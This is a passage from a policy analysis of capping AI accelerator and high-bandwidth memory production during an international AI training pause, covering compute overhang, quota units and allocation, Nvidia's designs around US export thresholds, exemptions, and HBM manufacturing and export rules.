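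A pause would directly reduce demand for new chips modestly, because the chips it freed could replace new ones for only a short time. At the end of 2025 the five largest frontier developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's central estimates. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users that year. If the other four did the same, a ban on all research and training at the five companies would have freed about 3 million H100-equivalents, less than three months' sales at the 2025 rate. A pause that allowed small experiments would free fewer.

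Investors' reactions could matter much more. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth depends on reserves or outside money, and lenders who were counting on better models might quickly withdraw their funding. Chipmakers, however, have a long queue of customers. If demand were three times TSMC's capacity, it could fall by two-thirds before the company had to idle a line. But some of that demand may not be real. In the chip shortage after 2020, customers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting something, and manufacturers ended up with excess capacity.

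No one has seen how the market would respond to a training pause, so any forecast is partly a guess. The stock seems more likely to reach two to four times its starting size than sixteen times, because sixteenfold growth would require spending to keep rising by well over half each year without the prospect of better models. Two to four times would still be a large overhang, and strong demand for inference could push the stock higher.

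### Chips that are busy with inference

Demand for tokens already exceeds supply, so inference could absorb a great many chips. But a fixed stock would serve more users over time as software and hardware improved. According to Li's figures in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, each H100-equivalent could handle nearly 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier. If such gains continued, demand would have to grow at least that fast to keep every chip busy.

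Governments could also require that all AI computing power serve outside customers, an option the AI Futures Project has raised. This would leave developers none for their own research. It would keep the chips in use but would not reduce their number. It might even increase the overhang, since a healthy market for inference would give companies a reason to buy more chips during the pause.

How many of these busy chips count as overhang depends on who might take them. A government that broke the agreement could cut off customers overnight, so all of them count when estimating breakout time. A company that waited for the pause to end would still have contracts to honour and would lose revenue on every chip it moved to training. OpenAI's even split in 2025, when it had around a billion users, suggests that a developer might return about half its fleet to research fairly soon. Using half the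 fleet instead of all of it would halve the largest runs in the table, a difference equal to only about half a year of normal growth in training runs.

Developers could also rent very large amounts of computing power, even from competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre, Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The price, which also covered part of a second site, was reportedly up to $15 billion a year. A rule that reserved part of the world's chips for outside customers after the pause would keep some of this capacity from developers, though inspectors would need to check that those customers weren't training frontier models.

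### Whether today's chips are already enough

Critics can object, with a good deal of evidence, that a production cap comes too late because the existing chips are enough to build a dangerous system. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. The world has perhaps 50 million. About 180 H100s could reach the treaty draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. A cap on new production would not prevent such runs, and better algorithms would lower the number of chips needed while the pause lasted.

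Whether a cap would still help depends on how much computing power a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between 10²⁶ and 10³¹ FLOP. The figures in the table then imply about a 49 per cent chance that a leading developer could cross it with its share of today's stock, and a 27 per cent chance that even the uncapped stock would not be enough. In the remaining 24 per cent of cases, the system would be within reach on the day the pause ended if production had been unlimited, but not if a replacement quota had been in force. The range is arbitrary, and a narrower one centred on today's largest runs would favour the critics. But a one-in-four chance of making the difference is considerable for a measure meant to prevent a catastrophe.

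The stock of chips limits more than the size of the largest training run. It also determines how many copies of a capable model can work at once after training, and how many experiments they can run. With sixteen times today's chips, a developer could run sixteen times as many automated researchers, even if today's stock had been enough to train the first one.

The objection is strongest against a cap used alone. If existing chips are dangerous, governments have to monitor them, as Scher and colleagues propose, whether or not they cap production. Unlimited production would make monitoring harder. If monitoring missed one per cent of chips, it would miss half a million H100-equivalents in a stock of 50 million, but 7.8 million in a stock of 780 million. That is more than the five largest frontier developers together were using at the end of 2025.

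## Defining and allocating a cap on accelerator output

### What to count

Two governments could agree on a replacement quota and still disagree widely about how much computing power it allowed, because that depends on the unit used to measure it. The table compares four Nvidia products in five possible units, based on the company's specifications, with the H100 set to 1. The H20 is a slowed-down H100 that Nvidia designed for China, the B300 is a data-centre accelerator from 2025, and the RTX 4090 is a gaming card.

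| Product | Number of chips | Wafer area | 16-bit arithmetic | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H20 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| B300 | 1 | about 2 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| RTX 4090 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.3 |

Chips would be the easiest unit for inspectors to count, but capping their number would give manufacturers a reason to make each one as powerful as possible. It also isn't obvious what counts as one chip. Nvidia's B300 contains two large dies that work as a single processor. In March 2025 Nvidia announced that it would start counting each die separately, which turned a planned rack of 72 processors into one of 144, but it later went back to 72. Cerebras makes an AI processor out of an entire wafer, which would count as one chip.

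Wafers are harder to redefine, since they come in a standard size and fabs track each one. But better designs and newer process nodes get more arithmetic out of the same wafer area. The B300 does about a quarter more 16-bit arithmetic per square millimetre than the H100, although TSMC makes both on closely related processes. A wafer cap would also have to separate wafers for AI chips from those for phones and laptops, which often come from the same fabs.

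Total processing performance (TPP), the main measure in American export rules, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations instead. These definitions agree for the H100, which performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The choice of precision matters more for newer chips like the B300, which Nvidia optimised for 4-bit arithmetic. The American rules use a chip's highest TPP at any precision, which makes a B300 worth 3.8 H100s, while the 16-bit figure makes it worth 2.5. A manufacturer allowed to use the 16-bit figure could therefore make about 50% more B300s under the same cap. A treaty would have to settle on one method,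 and using the highest TPP is safer if developers learn to train large models in 4-bit arithmetic.

None of the arithmetic measures captures memory bandwidth. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic performance but higher memory bandwidth, so it can be very good at inference. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest looking at memory bandwidth and the connections between chips in secondary checks, but consider these measures too complex and variable to trigger a pause. A production cap could include memory bandwidth more simply, by counting each chip's arithmetic performance or memory bandwidth relative to an H100, whichever is higher. An H20 would then use 1.2 H100-equivalents of quota instead of 0.15.

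A chip's rating can also change after sale. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that Intel sells server processors with features it can activate later through firmware. If a cap counted only active circuits, a manufacturer could ship accelerators with dormant circuits and activate them when the pause ended. The rating should include the potential performance of every circuit except those the factory has permanently disabled.

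### Replacing old chips with faster ones

Suppose owners retire 15 per cent of their chips each year and may buy one new chip for each old one. If the new chips are 2.5 times as fast as the ones they replace, total capacity after a year is

0.85 + 0.15 × 2.5 = 1.225

times what it was. The number of chips has stayed the same, but their capacity has grown by 22.5 per cent. Five years at that rate would bring it to about 2.8 times its starting size, as much growth as three years of output frozen at the pre-pause level.

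How long the growth lasts depends on chip design. If designers stopped after that one improvement, capacity would level off at 2.5 times its starting size once owners had replaced the whole fleet. But if new chips kept getting 1.4 times as fast each year, as AI chips in general have recently, capacity growth would eventually approach 40 per cent a year. Retiring fewer chips would only delay this.

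The calculation also assumes that the retired chips are of average speed, but owners tend to retire their slowest. If the retired chips ran at half the average speed and the new ones at 2.5 times the average, capacity would grow by 30 per cent in the first year.

A replacement quota therefore has to limit total performance. If chips with 15 per cent of the world's capacity went out of service, factories could make new chips of equal total capacity. If the new chips were 2.5 times as fast, that would mean two new chips for every five retired. Manufacturers would sell fewer chips as each one got faster, so they would have less reason to design faster ones, though customers would still pay for chips that used less electricity.

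A regulator could use the certificates of destruction that the draft treaty requires for broken chips to issue new quota, as long as each certificate recorded the chip's rating as well as its serial number.

### Which chips are AI chips?

Scher and colleagues define AI chips as specialised circuits designed mainly for AI computation, and leave the exact wording to an annex that negotiators would have to write. They think inspectors could recognise today's products by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised units for matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. Neither feature alone is enough to identify an AI chip. Many phones and laptops also have matrix units, and Fujitsu put high-bandwidth memory in the general-purpose processors of its Fugaku supercomputer. Cerebras makes AI chips that use memory on the wafer instead of high-bandwidth memory.

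Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others. For chips in use, they avoid this problem by applying thresholds to clusters. Any connected set of chips that could run AI would need monitoring if it exceeded 16 H100s in either arithmetic capacity or total memory (1,280 gigabytes). The memory test greatly reduces how many chips like the H20 an owner could connect without monitoring. Fourteen H20s with 96 gigabytes each would exceed the memory threshold, whereas the arithmetic threshold alone would allow 106.

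Chips at the factory are not yet part of any cluster, so a production cap needs a test for each product. Gaming cards make that difficult. An RTX 4090 can do a third as much arithmetic per second as an H100. Nvidia also sells desktop processors specifically for AI that come close to its data-centre products in many respects.

American export rules depend partly on whether a company designed or marketed a chip for data centres, but a company can change its marketing without changing the chip. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* still advises the Commerce Department to keep the distinction for now, because nobody has proposed a technical definition that chip designers could not get around. It recommends eventually finding such a definition and, in the meantime, monitoring whether consumer cards are going into large AI systems abroad.

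Al Ramiah and colleagues mention industry benchmarks such as MLPerf, which time how long a system takes to complete standard AI tasks. These results reflect memory and software as well as arithmetic. Companies now tune their systems to score as high as possible, but under a cap they would want low scores. A regulator would have to guard against the kind of cheating carmakers have used in emissions tests.

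### How Nvidia designed around American thresholds

Nvidia has already shown how quickly a chip designer can alter a product to fall outside a definition. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 accelerator with the connection cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and the same arithmetic performance. It later made a similar change to the H100 and sold the result as the H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, so the slower connections did not prevent large training runs.

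A year later the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under control. It also added a limit on performance density, meaning TPP divided by die area, so that companies could not replace one large chip with several small ones. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below a new threshold of 2,400. Its performance density was also low because Nvidia had disabled much of its large die. The rule did not restrict memory speed, so Nvidia kept the memory fast. For gamers in China, Nvidia released a version of the RTX 4090 with about 10% fewer processing cores, which brought its TPP just below 4,800.

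In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 as well, citing the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments. That summer the government let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

In January 2026 the US government issued another rule, which allowed case-by-case approval for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that a chipmaker had to have an independent laboratory confirm each product's performance. The chipmaker could also sell China no more than half the volume of a product that it sold in the United States. This rule was better written than the one from 2022 because it covered memory and required testing. But it came more than three years later,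 and in the meantime Nvidia sold many chips that the original rule was arguably meant to stop.

A production cap would be harder to game than an export threshold if it counted every chip in proportion to its performance. An export threshold treats a chip just below the line completely differently from one just above it, so companies design chips to fall just below. Under a proportional cap, they would gain little from such small changes. They would still have a reason to design products that fell outside the cap's definition altogether. The definition could therefore start at a performance rating low enough to include gaming cards, so that a chip designed to escape it would also be too slow to matter much.

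### Dividing the quota

Under a tight cap, permission to make chips would be very valuable. If 10 per cent of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents failed in a year, a replacement quota would allow 5 million new ones. If scarcity raised the price of each by $10,000, about a third of what an H100 cost in 2025, the quota would be worth $50 billion a year, and the allocation rule would determine who gets that money.

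Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that states coordinate their quotas and divide them among domestic manufacturers. They compare this with OPEC's limits on oil production and with the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for addictive medicines, which it sets according to expected legitimate demand. The simplest rule would give each company its past share, but the result depends on whether designers, fabs or buyers receive the quota. If designers received it in proportion to their sales, more than 60 per cent would go to Nvidia, while if fabs received it, almost all would go to TSMC. If buyers received it, most would go to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic would get almost nothing directly, because their cloud partners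 own virtually all the chips they use.

Allocating the cap by past share of production is easy to negotiate because it leaves the strongest companies roughly where they were. It also rewards any company that anticipates the cap and increases production beforehand. To avoid this, the baseline would have to predate the first serious talk of a cap, which would penalise newer companies that had grown since then.

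An auction would give the $50 billion to governments instead. Established firms would lose the most, and buyers with little money would struggle to get chips. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes using auction revenue to pay for AI infrastructure and auditors in emerging economies. The proposal is modeled on the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005 and lets companies trade permits to emit carbon dioxide under an overall cap. Christoph would also weight permits by risk, to reward developers who put safety first and accept independent evaluation.

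Governments in the European carbon market initially issued too many permits, partly because they lacked reliable figures for past emissions, and by 2007 the permit price had fallen almost to zero. Many power companies received their permits free and still charged customers for them. A chip regulator would have better data on output, but free permits would give chipmakers a similar windfall.

Trading moves permits to whoever will pay most for them, which is usually efficient. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) argues for market incentives on the grounds that AI companies rely too much on scale and too little on efficiency, and that the cost of computing has pushed academics and smaller firms aside. A cap would raise the price of chips, so it might make both groups worse off unless they received some permits free. More efficient methods would also have a drawback during a training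 pause, since they would reduce the number of chips needed to train a prohibited model.

Permits to make chips would need two restrictions that carbon markets mostly lack. First, they should expire each year. Europe's carbon market lets companies save unused permits for later years, but chipmakers allowed to do this might hold back permits during the pause and use them all as it ended. Second, there should be a limit on how many permits one buyer can hold, because otherwise a developer with enough money could buy up most of the new capacity.

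Dividing the quota among states would probably be harder. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes a cap in the AI Futures Project's scenario that covers both robots and AI chips. The cap would limit growth in their production to fourfold a year and allow the United States 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, about a hundred times the world's present stock. A limit that loose would have no effect on chips at today's growth rates, but permits in the scenario still become expensive because demand is so great. The reviewer expects the cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and sees no natural point of agreement. The United States would object to a limit based on the number of robots each country already had, while a limit per person would reduce China's lead.

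For AI chips alone, these positions would presumably be reversed. The United States owns far more chips, so it would prefer allocation by past shares, while China, with about four times as many people, would prefer allocation by population. If one agreement covered both chips and robots, each side might concede something on one to gain on the other.

Smaller states could receive chips in return for accepting the rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only countries with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. Plan A would similarly promise computing power to middle powers that joined. It projects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading developer's computing power, and presents this distribution as protection against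 one company or government becoming too powerful.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes the danger of spreading computing power among more holders. During the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would have enough computing power and software to start a very fast jump to superintelligence, and only one would need to do so secretly. A replacement quota would reduce this problem but not remove it, since a fixed stock can still be divided among more holders. During a pause that depends on nobody defecting, it seems wiser to offer smaller states access to chips in monitored data centres than to let each build its own stock.

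### Exemptions

The draft treaty lets its technical body exempt training runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, unless the United States or China objects. Inspectors can check the code and data of a run, but they cannot tell from an accelerator whether its buyer will use it to study proteins or to train a language model. An exemption from a production cap would therefore be much easier to abuse than one for a training run.

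Exempt buyers could also accumulate a large stock of chips. If they added 5 per cent to a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents each year, they would have almost 8 million after three years, more than four times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Governments could avoid this by reserving part of the quota for science and medicine, so that those chips counted towards the total. Reserving one-twentieth of a 5-million quota would set aside 250,000 H100-equivalents a year and leave slightly fewer for commercial buyers. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public AI supercomputer, has about 5,400 accelerators, each roughly equivalent to an H100, so the reserve would be enough for about 46 such machines a year.

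Chips for safety research are the hardest to allocate. A pause is supposed to give researchers time to study existing models, and they need computing power to do so. But much of this work also helps to make models more capable, and every large developer could describe some of its research as safety work. Reserving computing time in monitored data centres would work better than allocating chips, because inspectors could withdraw the time if researchers used it for something else.

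*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* observes that controls on addictive medicines have done little to raise prices or slow innovation, but that patients occasionally face severe shortages. Any quota based on expected need risks similar problems. A chip regulator would also have to forecast demand, and underestimating it would leave hospitals short of chips, while overestimating it would add to the overhang.

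### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

A cap on accelerators would leave a very large amount of computing power in ordinary devices, but Plan A estimates that a defector would need 5 to 10 per cent of those devices to train a frontier model. Small devices are much less useful for training than their combined computing power suggests, because they have little memory and slow connections. The largest successful training run across distant sites has reached only about a thousandth of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and it used data-centre accelerators.

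At present growth rates, output of these devices would roughly double by the mid-2030s, which would trigger Plan A's fallback. A defector would then need only half as large a share of that output. Under the fallback, governments would cap the output of ordinary chips and let manufacturers trade permits, but allow unlimited production of chips redesigned so that they could not train AI. Buyers would not need a licence, but until redesigned chips were available, they would pay more for a device with an unmodified chip, as if it were taxed.

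The redesign may be difficult. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to keep them available for gamers. Soon afterwards it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one of the cards, and within about a year miners had defeated the limits on the rest. Removing the matrix units from the silicon would be more secure, but phones use them for photographs and translation, and gaming cards use them to sharpen images.

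The trigger also depends on algorithms not improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the share of today's devices needed to match today's frontier models would drop from 5 to 10 per cent to about 1 per cent or less within two years. Limiting consumer chips would then support a pause much less than limiting research into more efficient training.

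## Limiting high-bandwidth memory

A production cap on accelerators has to define what counts as an accelerator, and Nvidia has shown how quickly a designer can work around such a definition. Governments could also limit the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that leading accelerators need. Phones and gaming cards don't use HBM, so a limit would affect AI almost entirely. But memory matters more for running models than for training them, so the limit could easily slow the running of models rather than the training that the pause targets.

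### Why accelerators wait for memory

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, running on a single H100. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, give the H100's memory as 80 gigabytes, read at about 3 terabytes per second. Reading the weights once takes

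70 GB ÷ 3,000 GB per second ≈ 23 milliseconds

Generating each token takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in all, which an H100 can do in 0.07 milliseconds. The processor spends over 99 per cent of its time waiting for data from memory, and the user gets about 43 tokens a second.

Companies reduce the waiting by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. But each user also needs memory for a cache, the model's working record of the conversation, and *TileLens* (2026) explains that memory capacity therefore limits the number of users served at once. If each cache took up one gigabyte, ten would fit beside the weights. The H100 would then read all 80 gigabytes for every ten tokens and produce about 375 tokens a second.

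Nvidia's B200, with 192 gigabytes of memory at 8 terabytes per second, would have room for 122 conversations and produce about 5,100 tokens a second. That is nearly 14 times the H100's output, although the B200 does only a little over twice as much arithmetic. The gap is this wide because the model almost fills the H100's memory, leaving little room for conversations. Two H100s that split the model's weights would produce about 3,400 tokens a second if the link between them caused no delay.

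In training, the processor handles many tokens together and reuses each weight many times after reading it from memory, so arithmetic usually limits the speed. Reading a user's prompt works the same way. *FengHuang* (2025) found that, for the model Qwen3, generating tokens needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation as reading the prompt.

But a growing part of training resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, so slower memory would slow this kind of training too.

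### How manufacturers build a stack

An HBM stack usually has 8 or 12 dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on top of a base die that connects them to the processor. The stack is fast mainly because this connection has so many data lines, 1,024 in older generations and 2,048 in the newest, HBM4. A circuit board has no room for that many wires, so the stack has to sit beside the processor inside the same package, which requires advanced packaging.

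The manufacturer etches narrow holes into a DRAM wafer and fills them with metal to carry power and data up the stack. It then grinds down the back of the wafer until the metal shows, and adds tiny solder bumps to both sides. The machines that make these vertical connections are the main bottleneck when a company converts an ordinary DRAM line to HBM, so analysts measure HBM capacity by how many wafers they can process. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* put the capacity of SK Hynix, the largest producer, at about 150,000 wafers a month in late 2025.

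Manufacturers then align the dies to within a few thousandths of a millimetre and bond them. Samsung and Micron press and heat each die onto the stack separately. SK Hynix melts all the solder in one step and fills the gaps with a moulding compound, which is faster and carries heat away better. For HBM4, SK Hynix and Samsung changed the base die from a simple pass-through to a logic chip, which they developed with foundries. Finally, the manufacturer tests the stack, and then the customer does. Failing the customer's tests can cause months of delay.

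A single failed bond can ruin a stack of memory dies. In a simple model from Patel and colleagues, where each bond has a 99 per cent chance of success, 92 per cent of stacks with eight dies survive, 89 per cent with twelve and 85 per cent with sixteen. Real losses grow faster with each added die because small misalignments add up. But Patel and colleagues think manufacturers lose more output on the wafer, before stacking, partly because it is hard to deliver enough power to the upper dies.

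The vertical connections also take up space. SK Hynix's HBM3 stores only a little over half as many bits per square millimetre as its DDR4, an ordinary kind of DRAM. CNAS estimates that a gigabyte of HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of standard memory. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) forecasts that HBM will take 22 per cent of DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 and supply 9 per cent of the bits, which would imply a slightly lower ratio, just under three.

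HBM is also the leading cause of GPU failures, according to data-centre operators' figures cited by Patel and colleagues. Nobody can readily swap a stack inside a finished package, so one bad stack usually means replacing the whole accelerator. A memory quota for replacements would have to allow for whole accelerators rather than single stacks.

### Suppliers and generations in 2026

In the second quarter of 2026 SK Hynix had 50 per cent of the HBM market, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15. Most of the revenue still came from HBM3E, the generation before HBM4.

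HBM4 was just becoming available. Samsung passed validation first, while TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that a synchronisation fault had delayed SK Hynix's mass production until the third quarter. The delay may have been short, since Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*, dated the first volume shipments to the end of June.

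The next generation is HBM4E. Samsung sent samples to customers in May and SK Hynix did so in June, according to *HBM4E竞速开启，SK海力士与三星电子抢跑* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经). Micron plans to increase production during 2027.

The table's figures for the three older generations come from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), a paper by two Google researchers. The HBM4E bandwidth is calculated from the speed of the samples, assuming the connection is as wide as HBM4's.

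| Generation | Introduced | Bandwidth per stack | Largest stack | Nvidia accelerator and its memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 2022 | 0.8 TB/s | 24 GB | H100, 80 GB |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1.25 TB/s | 48 GB | B300, 288 GB |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2 TB/s | 64 GB | Rubin, about 288 GB |
| HBM4E | 2027 (expected) | 3.6 to 4.1 TB/s | 48 GB (samples) | Rubin Ultra, 384 GB (expected) |

Nvidia asked for faster HBM4 than the standard required, so the stacks it uses exceed the 2 terabytes per second in the table. The Rubin Ultra figure comes from TrendForce. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to have 1,024 gigabytes, though the two sources may define a single GPU differently. Cloud companies' custom chips are catching up in memory capacity, with most moving from 96 or 192 gigabytes to 216 or 288 in 2026.

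### From gigabytes to accelerators

If accelerators need HBM, a cap on the gigabytes shipped sets a ceiling on how many accelerators companies can build:

accelerators ≤ gigabytes of HBM shipped ÷ gigabytes per accelerator

I-Connect007's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* reports TrendForce's forecast of over 30 billion gigabits of HBM for 2026, or about 3.75 billion gigabytes. That would be enough for 13 million B300s, or about 33 million H100-equivalents at 2.5 per B300. The sales trend gives about 30 million H100-equivalents for the year, so memory is evidently near its limit already. A replacement quota of 5 million H100-equivalents would need only about 15 per cent of 2026's HBM.

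The ceiling depends on how much memory designers put in each accelerator, and they could use less. If they paired a processor as fast as the B300's with 96 gigabytes, the same 3.75 billion gigabytes would be enough for 39 million accelerators, or nearly 100 million H100-equivalents, though logic wafers and packaging would run out before the memory did.

Such chips would be poor at inference, but developers could still train on them by using known ways to save memory, such as recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, or moving some of the data to ordinary DRAM. According to Patel and colleagues, developers use these methods less whenever a new chip has more memory, but they could return to them. A cap on gigabytes alone would therefore tend to limit inference but not training, the reverse of what Scher and colleagues want.

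Even without such a change, computing capacity is growing faster than memory. TrendForce expected HBM consumption to rise by 70 per cent in 2026, while the computing capacity sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. AI chips already take nearly all the HBM, so most of the difference has to come from more computing capacity per gigabyte, which would be growing by almost half each year. If that continued for three years, factories could make about three times as much computing capacity a year from a frozen supply of HBM. Governments would have to lower the memory cap regularly or add a cap on computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents.

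### Stack height, bandwidth and the next generation

Governments could also limit the quality of HBM instead of its quantity. Limiting stack height would achieve little, because height determines how much a stack holds, while bandwidth depends mainly on the connection at the bottom. The B200 and the B300 both read their memory at about 8 terabytes per second, but the B300 has 288 gigabytes, 96 more than the B200, because its stacks have twelve layers instead of eight. In the example with 70 billion weights, the extra memory would raise output by only about a fifth, though it would matter more for larger models and longer conversations.

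The limit could even backfire. If manufacturers had to stop at eight layers, they could use the same number of memory dies to make 50% more stacks, each with full bandwidth. If packaging capacity grew to match, the world might be able to generate more tokens than before.

Very tall stacks are already difficult to make. The stack has to be level with the processor beside it, and the industry's standards body has already raised the maximum height from 720 to 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard wafer. To go beyond 16 layers, manufacturers will probably need thinner dies or hybrid bonding, which joins dies without solder bumps. TrendForce (2025) reported that manufacturers plan to use hybrid bonding for 20-layer stacks of HBM5. A 16-layer limit would have little effect on manufacturers for the next few years.

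A limit on bandwidth per stack would do more. It would slow token generation, and the parts of reinforcement learning that rely on it, almost in proportion to the cut in bandwidth, but would not affect most other training. Designers could compensate by adding stacks, but memory fits along only two edges of the processor because other connections need the remaining two.

Cloud companies would then have to buy more accelerators to serve the same customers, and each would have its full arithmetic capacity. Without a cap on accelerators, limiting bandwidth could therefore enlarge the overhang for training.

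Freezing HBM at its current generation would have a similar effect but take longer to show. HBM4 is already shipping, so a freeze now would mainly stop HBM4E. A Micron engineer quoted in *Hot Chips '26* (Fireside Alpha, 2026) said that HBM bandwidth doubles about every two years. At that rate, accelerators would miss a 2.8-fold improvement over a three-year pause.

The freeze would affect custom chips less. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) forecasts that HBM3E will still make up 56 per cent of their HBM demand in 2028. The freeze would also have to specify speeds, since manufacturers make memory faster within a generation. HBM3E, for example, has the same number of data lines as HBM3 but is about 50 per cent faster.

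Limits on memory quality are therefore a poor way to prevent a training pause from creating an overhang. They make more sense if inference itself is dangerous. Governments worried about thousands of automated researchers working on new models might well want to slow token generation, and limiting memory bandwidth would be a good way to do that.

### What designers could use instead

Ordinary memory is the most available substitute for HBM, but it works badly for generating tokens. By Ma and Patterson's figures, matching the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack takes 32 modules of DDR5, the current standard DRAM for servers, and nearly ten times the power. The low-power version made for phones takes as many modules but only about two and a half times the power of the HBM4 stack. Graphics memory is a better substitute, and mid-range AI chips already use it. It needs less than half as much wafer capacity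 per gigabyte as HBM, according to TrendForce (2025), but chips that use it, such as the RTX 4090, have much lower memory bandwidth.

High-bandwidth flash may be a bigger gap in a memory cap. It stacks the kind of memory that phones and laptops use for storage. Ma and Patterson expect one stack to hold 512 gigabytes and to read data as fast as a basic HBM4 stack. Writing wears flash out, and each read takes longer to start, so it could store a model's weights but not the constantly changing cache. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) gives the size of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model as 746 gigabytes, which would fit in two of these stacks. An accelerator would still need some HBM, but perhaps much less.

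Another option is to put the memory on the processor itself, as Cerebras does. According to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026), the company's wafer-sized chips don't need to fetch weights from outside the chip. But each wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, so Llama 4 Maverick would need 17 wafers. Ma and Patterson consider this approach insufficient alone and note that Cerebras and Groq, which also tried it, both had to add external memory later. Putting memory on the processor also uses a lot of advanced logic capacity, which is already scarce.

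Software changes would help developers work around a limit without new hardware. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the weight data the processor has to read, usually with some loss of quality. Developers could also spread a model over more of the accelerators they already own. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and limiting new memory would not reduce that.

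### The American export control of December 2024

The United States has restricted where HBM can be sent, but no government has capped its production. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence to send HBM to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It also covers HBM that foreign companies, including SK Hynix and Samsung, make with American technology. Officials apply a presumption of denial if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in one of those countries.

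The rule covers memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack's area. Every stack in production at the time exceeded that, with an HBM3 stack at roughly 7. The Bureau chose bandwidth density so that companies could not escape the rule by using more, smaller stacks. The definition applies to any DRAM above the threshold, whether or not it meets the industry's HBM standard. A production cap could use most of this definition, but would need to add high-bandwidth flash, which isn't DRAM.

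The rule does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, because other rules cover finished chips. That distinction may become harder to draw as designers move computing into the base die. The rule also exempts stacks with a density below 3.3 that American or allied companies send abroad for packaging. In some cases the sender has to compare the number of stacks it shipped with the number in the finished chips, and a difference of more than 1 per cent stops further shipments until someone explains it. That margin would be generous for a worldwide cap, since 1 per cent of 2026's HBM is enough for about 130,000 B300s.

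Chinese buyers stocked up before the control took effect. The Bureau announced it on 2 December and gave companies until the end of the month to comply with the HBM provisions. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that December, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. That could supply roughly 0.9 to 1.4 million accelerators, at five to eight stacks each. Announcing a production cap a month in advance could lead to similar stockpiling, unless the cap also counted recent shipments and unsold stock.

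Some HBM kept reaching China afterwards. Patel and colleagues described a network of companies that packaged HBM with processors slow enough to export legally, so that buyers in China could remove the HBM and reuse it. A production cap would not have this weakness, because memory would count toward the cap before anyone packaged it.

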